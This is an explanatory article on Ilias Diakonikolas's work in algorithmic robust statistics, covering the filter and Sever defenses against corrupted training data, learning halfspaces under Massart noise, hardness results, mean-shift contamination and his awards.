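The difference was greater for covariance. In tests with 5% fake points and up to 100 dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, while the excess error of Lai and colleagues' method was between 0.1 and 2. The authors report similar results with other kinds of fake data, but they chose those kinds themselves, and an adversary who designs data against the filter might do more damage.

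The second experiment used genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. In 2008 John Novembre and colleagues had found that plotting these data along the two directions in which they vary most gives a picture resembling a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added fake points, which destroyed the picture. The filter largely restored it, while pruning did not. Of the other methods they tried, only Lai and colleagues' method gave a recognizable map, and it was more skewed than the filter's.

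The authors judged these maps by eye, since no correct answer exists to measure them against. The filter also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four data points. A method that selects unusual points cannot distinguish a fake group from a small real one, which matters in a medical study if the rare cases are the interesting ones.

### Sever: regression and spam filtering

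Most machine learning fits a model rather than estimating a mean. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended the filter to model fitting. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford replaced Moitra as a coauthor.

A data point's gradient describes how strongly, and in which direction, the point pulls on the model's parameters. Once the model fits the data as well as it can, these pulls cancel out. Fake points that have distorted the model must be pulling hard in a common direction, which produces excess variance in the gradients. Sever fits the model as usual, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the points with the most extreme gradients along it, and fits the model again. The guarantee again does not depend on the dimension, but the error is of order √ε, so reducing the corrupted fraction ε from 4% to 1% only halves it.

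In the first test, the model predicted the activity of potential drugs from 410 measurements, with 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The researchers added fake points designed to make the model predict zero for every compound. With 10% fake points, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on the original data. Most of the other defenses did worse than no defense because they mainly removed good points, which gave the fake ones more influence.

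The second test used a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, with 5,116 features. The error was 3% without fake emails. With 1% fake emails, the most damaging attack raised Sever's error to 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the other methods.

With 3% fake emails, Sever's error reached 13.53%. It was at most 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but much higher in the other six. In those six, Sever missed some fake emails at first because the distorted model classified them correctly, so they had no effect on the fit. Sever could detect them only after it had removed other fake emails and fitted the model again. It had been limited to two rounds of removal. With a third, the error in all six attacks fell to 7.4% or less.

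These were encouraging results for 2018, but they came from linear models and a few thousand examples. The authors also tuned one setting of the models on the uncorrupted data, which would not be available in a real attack. They added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, so the 7.4% does not predict how Sever would do against a new attack.

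## Wisconsin since 2019: noisy labels, a textbook and major prizes

Diakonikolas moved from USC to the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2019. Before the move, he submitted his most prominent paper of that year, on learning from data with wrong labels. By December it had won the Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The conference received 6,743 submissions that year, according to UW–Madison Computer Sciences' *UW-Madison Dept. of Computer Sciences professors Diakonikolas and Tzamos* (2019).

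UW–Madison has since awarded him an H.I. Romnes Faculty Fellowship for 2024–25 (UW–Madison, *Past winners H.I. Romnes Faculty Fellowship*) and the Sheldon B. Lubar professorship, which he held by May 2025 (Robey, 2025, *Ilias Diakonikolas wins ACM Grace Hopper Award for breakthrough techniques*).

### Labels with unknown error rates

The filter's guarantees require clean data from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) made no such assumption and restricted the noise instead. Themis Gouleakis had been Diakonikolas's postdoctoral researcher at USC, and Christos Tzamos was a colleague at Wisconsin.

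Their algorithm receives points with positive or negative labels. A halfspace determined the correct labels, but noise has flipped some of them. If every label flips with the same probability, polynomial-time algorithms have existed since the 1990s. If an adversary can choose which labels to change, theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can reliably do even slightly better than guessing. Massart noise lies between these cases, with each point's label flipping with its own unknown probability, from zero up to a fixed bound η. This is a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on some points than on others.

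In 1988 Robert Sloan asked whether an efficient algorithm could learn disjunctions under this kind of noise. Disjunctions are rules such as "spam if it contains this word or that one" and are a special case of halfspaces. Edith Cohen asked the same about all halfspaces in 1997. By 2019 there had been almost no progress. Even with η at 1%, nobody knew of an efficient algorithm that could guarantee an error of 49%.

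The usual way to fit a classifier is stochastic gradient descent, which moves the boundary in small steps to reduce a penalty, or loss. Researchers prefer a convex loss because the descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. In the loss that Diakonikolas and his coauthors used, a misclassified point at distance r from the boundary adds (1−λ)r and a correctly classified one subtracts λr, where λ is close to η. If a point's label disagrees with the boundary's prediction with probability e, its average loss is therefore (e−λ)r.

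If every label flips with probability exactly η, this works well. Points on the correct side of the boundary contribute about zero and points on the wrong side add to the loss, so the true boundary has the lowest loss. Under Massart noise, some points have labels that flip with probability below η. On the correct side, these points lower the loss, and they lower it more the farther they are from the boundary. The descent can then reduce the loss by moving the boundary far from a few clean points, even if this misclassifies many noisy ones.

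For example, suppose η is 40% and the true rule labels points on a map positive if they are north of the center and negative if they are south. Of these points, 10% have clean labels. Half of these lie 100 miles east and 1 mile north of the center, and half lie 100 miles west and 1 mile south. The other 90% have labels that flip 40% of the time. Half of these lie 1 mile west and 1 mile north, and half lie 1 mile east and 1 mile south.

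With λ = 0.4, the true boundary has an average loss of −0.04, because the clean points are only a mile from it. A boundary that runs north–south and labels the east positive has an average loss of −3.82, because the clean points are 100 miles from it and still on the correct side. The descent ends within a few degrees of this second boundary, with all the noisy points on the wrong side. The resulting classifier disagrees with 54% of the labels, compared with 36% for the true boundary.

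Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, for any convex loss, there are data on which minimizing it does no better than guessing.

Even so, the failed run in the example classified the distant points correctly, and something similar happens in general. A good run ends with a negative average loss. If the error rate were above λ beyond every cutoff distance from the boundary, the average loss would be positive. So there must be some cutoff beyond which the error rate is at most about η. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

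1. Run stochastic gradient descent to find a boundary.
2. Use the data to find a cutoff distance beyond which the boundary's error rate is at most about η.
3. Classify the points beyond the cutoff by this boundary, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining points.

In the example, the first run classifies the clean points. The second run receives only the noisy points and finds a boundary that puts them on the correct side, so the overall error falls to 36%. Each run classifies a large enough share of the points that a polynomial number of runs suffices. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces, each with a cutoff, applied in order. Its error is at most η plus a margin that the user can make arbitrarily small.

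The researchers had first tried to solve the problem with a single run, according to TWIML AI, a machine learning podcast that interviewed Diakonikolas in 2020. While proving that a single run can't solve the whole problem, they noticed that it solves part of it.

### Can an efficient algorithm do better than η?

The main limit of the result is that η, the maximum rate at which any point's label flips, can be far above the error of the best halfspace. If labels flip 40% of the time for one point in forty and never for the others, the true halfspace disagrees with only 1% of the labels, but the algorithm guarantees only that the error will be no more than about 40%. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) called the guarantee a breakthrough but noted that a full solution would come close to the best possible error.

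Later work suggests that no efficient algorithm can do this for arbitrary data. In *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm, which sees only approximate averages over the data, can guarantee an error below a constant times η. This holds even if the best halfspace is almost never wrong.

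They adapted the hidden-direction construction from their 2016 barrier for robust estimation. The positive and the negative points each look Gaussian in every direction but one, and along that direction their low moments nearly match a Gaussian's. A halfspace cannot directly produce such labels, because it would give nearly the same average answer on the positive points as on the negative ones. This follows from the polynomial argument used in the 2009 theorem on fooling halfspaces. The construction therefore uses a curved boundary and treats products of coordinates as new coordinates, which makes the boundary flat. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes a straight line in the coordinates x² and y².

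In *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Nasser and Tiegel (2022) removed the unknown constant by proving that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below η, for any η up to one half. Their theorem holds even if every label flips with probability either zero or η, as in the example with one point in forty. The problem becomes easy only if the best halfspace errs so rarely that a sufficiently large batch of data probably contains no wrong labels.

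However, statistical query bounds can overstate how many samples a problem requires. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding a pattern in a noisy four-dimensional array of numbers with side length p. Statistical query algorithms need at least on the order of p³ samples, but a standard method based on linear algebra needs only about p².

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) addressed this concern in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* with a result about all polynomial-time algorithms. The result assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard. In this problem, someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many random lists, each with an accompanying number. To compute that number, they multiply each entry in the random list by the matching secret entry, add the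 products, take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and add a small error. The task is to tell these results from random numbers.

Diakonikolas and colleagues showed how to convert such data into labeled points. If the results come from a secret list, the labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise. If the results are random, the labels are almost unrelated to the points, so no classifier can predict them well. An efficient learner with an error far below η could tell the two cases apart and so solve the cryptographic problem.

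This theorem applies when η is a small constant, and it again rules out only errors below some constant times η. For a bound as high as 40%, the evidence still comes from results about statistical query algorithms.

Better accuracy is possible when the distribution of the points meets certain conditions. In *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020), Diakonikolas, Tzamos, Vasilis Kontonis and Nikos Zarifis aimed to recover the true halfspace to any desired accuracy. Diakonikolas told TWIML AI that stochastic gradient descent works without repeated runs if the points are neither too concentrated nor too sparse anywhere. But users may not know whether their data meet such a condition. "Testable" learners therefore check the data first, and their guarantee holds whenever they return a classifier. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*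 (2026) applies this approach to Massart noise.

### The partnership with Daniel Kane

Kane, who worked with Diakonikolas on two of these hardness results, has been his most frequent collaborator. ML Anthology's *Diakonikolas, Ilias* lists 103 machine learning conference papers from 2014 to 2025, and Kane coauthored more than 60 of them, including 12 of the 14 from 2022. Many of their papers give algorithms, and many others prove that efficient algorithms cannot do much better.

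Diakonikolas and Kane have also done much to organize algorithmic robust statistics as a field. Their 2019 survey, which grew out of a chapter for the book *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, covers about 100 papers, according to TWIML AI. They use a single condition on the clean data, called stability, to explain both the filter and a related method based on convex optimization. Roughly, the clean data are stable if removing a small share of the points barely changes their average or variance in any direction. To apply these methods to a new family of distributions, researchers can check this condition instead of repeating the whole analysis.

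Cambridge University Press published their textbook, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, in 2023. ACM, the main professional society for computing, calls it "an essential resource for this emerging field". Statisticians also use it. Maleki and colleagues, for example, cite it on the gap between what is statistically possible in robust estimation and what efficient algorithms can achieve.

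In 2025 one of their joint papers won the Mark Fulk Best Student Paper Award at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *UW–Madison Team Honored with Best Student Paper Award*). This is presumably the COLT best paper award that Georgia Tech lists in Diakonikolas's biography. They wrote the paper with Lisheng Ren, Diakonikolas's doctoral student. It studies disjunctions, the rules in Sloan's question, but without Massart's limit on the noise, and gives a faster algorithm for finding a good disjunction when the data only mostly fit one. Diakonikolas said that progress on this problem "had stalled for twenty years".

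### A weaker adversary

When an adversary can replace some of the data with anything, the error of an estimated mean cannot fall below a certain limit, even with unlimited data. In *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) studied a weaker adversary that does not impose such a limit. Kane was again a co-author.

In this model, every point is a center plus random Gaussian scatter with standard deviation 1 in every direction. At least 51% of the points are expected to share the center that the algorithm has to find. The adversary chooses the centers of the others but cannot control their scatter. For example, identical thermometers have random errors of the same typical size, but some of them hang in the sun.

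Earlier researchers had shown that the error can then approach zero as the number of samples grows. Because the distribution of the scatter is known, an algorithm with unlimited data could remove its effect and recover how the centers are distributed. More than half of them would be at a single point, the true mean. An adversary who can choose only the centers cannot fake this pattern, although one who can choose the points themselves can.

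To remove the blur and find the mean within a distance r, any method needs a number of samples that grows like 2 to a power proportional to 1/r², so very high accuracy is possible in theory but impractical. If the constant in the exponent were 1, getting within 0.25 would take about 65,000 samples, and getting within 0.1 would take about 10³⁰.

Earlier methods that could reach any accuracy had to check a number of directions that grows exponentially with the dimension d. The new algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues runs in time polynomial in d and the number of samples. It uses roughly d/r² samples plus the exponential term, which does not depend on d.

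The algorithm begins with a rough estimate of the mean and looks for directions in which that estimate could be wrong. It measures how far the points spread from the estimate in each direction, after subtracting the spread that random scatter would cause. It gives distant points exponentially smaller weights, so the adversary cannot create many misleading directions by placing centers far away.

More than half of the points share the true center, so any sizable error in the estimate causes extra spread. The algorithm keeps the few directions with extra spread and ignores the rest, where the estimate is already accurate. For r = 0.25, one round reduces a million dimensions to roughly 16,000, ignoring constants. Further rounds reduce the number to around 1/r², or 16, small enough for an exhaustive search over directions.

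Unlike the filter, which removes suspicious points, this algorithm removes directions that no longer matter. It also tolerates corruption of up to 49% of the data, while the 2016 guarantee requires the corrupted fraction to be small. But the scatter must be Gaussian with a known covariance. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies which other distributions allow the error to approach zero.

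### Prizes in 2025 and 2026

On May 21, 2025, ACM announced that Diakonikolas had won the 2024 Grace Murray Hopper Award, which comes with $35,000. The award recognizes a single major contribution that a computing professional made at the age of 35 or younger. He received it for new techniques for robustly estimating high-dimensional distributions and for applications of those techniques.

In 2026 he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, one of 223 awarded among more than 5,000 applicants, according to UW–Madison. The fellowships recognize a scholar's career so far and promise rather than a single result.

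*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, the 2019 journal version of the 2016 filter result, won the 2026 Gödel Prize. Diakonikolas shares the prize with his coauthors Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart. ACM's theory group and the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) award it each year, and UC San Diego, where Kane is a professor, says it is widely regarded as the field's most prestigious honor. The prize committee wrote in EATCS's *The 2026 Gödel Prize* that the paper "fundamentally changed our understanding" of which robust learning problems efficient algorithms can solve in high dimensions. The prize does not cover the simultaneous paper by Lai, Rao and Vempala.

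### Public statements on robust machine learning

In the 2020 podcast, Diakonikolas argued that machine learning methods depend too heavily on their assumptions about data, and that even "a very tiny deviation from the assumed model" can make an algorithm "very very fragile". According to the interview, much research on adversarial attacks assumes that a model learned from clean data and then receives manipulated inputs, but Diakonikolas studies models that learn from corrupted data. One practical use of his work is defense against data poisoning, in which malicious users insert fake training data to make a system misbehave.

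The interview also covered why few practitioners had adopted these methods. The methods rely on spectral computations, such as finding the direction of greatest variance, and are less automatic than machine learning practitioners want. Many real problems are also non-convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find a good solution. Diakonikolas said he was trying to reformulate such problems so that ordinary gradient descent would be enough. Later that year, at another machine learning conference, he and three coauthors published a paper on robustly estimating a mean by gradient descent.

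He gave a seminar at Georgia Tech in April 2026. In the abstract, he called robustness "a basic requirement for trustworthy machine learning" and described his research as an effort to achieve it without prohibitive amounts of computation. For future work, he named efficient learning of more complex nonlinear models and robustness to corruption that is not the worst possible. The latter description fits the mean-shift model. Neither the abstract nor the podcast summary discusses AI risk or governance.
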